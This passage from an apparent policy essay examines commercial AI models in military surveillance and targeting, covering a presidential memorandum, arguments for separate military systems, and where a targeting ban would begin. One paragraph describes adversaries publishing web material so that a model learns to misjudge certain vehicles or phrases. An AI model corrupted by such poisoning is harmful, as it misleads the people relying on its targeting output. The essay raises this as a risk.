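The June memorandum is binding only in a limited sense. It tells agencies to respect civil liberties and not to conduct "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance, which again raises the question of what the law allows. Citizens could not enforce the memorandum in court if they thought an agency had violated it. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

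### Keeping commercial models out of targeting

Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker reject much of this debate in *Mind the Gap* (2024). They argue that discussion of AI and national security has focused on hypothetical dangers, such as chatbots that help build biological weapons, and has neglected the use of AI in intelligence, surveillance and target selection. They conclude that military systems may need to be entirely separate from commercial models.

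Part of their argument concerns training data. A commercial model learns from enormous amounts of public text and images, including personal information, and no developer can reliably prevent that information from contributing to surveillance or targeting. An enemy who knows that a model learns from the web could also publish material designed to make it misjudge certain vehicles or phrases, and a military customer that did not collect the training data could hardly check for it. Keeping a person in charge of the final decision doesn't remove either problem, because that person sees what the model has already selected.

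On this view, a red line at autonomous weapons is in the wrong place. Rosen does not call for a ban, but makes the related point that neither law nor policy has dealt adequately with civilian harm from AI that helps generate targets while leaving the decision to a person. The Internet Governance Project defends Anthropic's limits by warning of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's answer over their own judgement. But the warning applies at least as much to the decision support that Anthropic allowed.

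The best objection to removing commercial models is that targeting might not become more careful. The preliminary investigation of the Minab strike blamed an outdated American database. An officer without a language model has to read hundreds of reports in the same few hours and may miss the one that mentions a school. A military model built from scratch could also be wrong, and fewer people would have tested it. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker could reply that a narrow system is easier to test because it has one job, and that a military that controls the training data can at least trace an error. Ukraine's defence ministry got better results with specialised models for drone footage, which supports their case on image recognition. The evidence is much weaker for summarising reports, where general-purpose models are strongest.

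A ban on using commercial models for targeting would also have to define where targeting begins, which would be hard. It could cover a model that ranks vehicles as targets, but a model that translates a phone call may lead to the same strike. CSIS analysts have proposed counting targeting software as a weapon, which is milder than a ban because a commercial model inside that software would have to pass a weapons review rather than be excluded.

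American policy takes the opposite approach. Under the June memorandum, agencies are to adapt what is already available unless security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable, in which case they may customise models or develop their own. A critique in Tech Policy Press argues that renting systems such as Maven discourages the military from building the skills to do the work itself. The longer that continues, the more a separation would cost. A developer could still keep its own closed model out of targeting by refusing to make exceptions for governments, but only the armed forces or a law binding them could keep out every commercial model, including those anyone can download.
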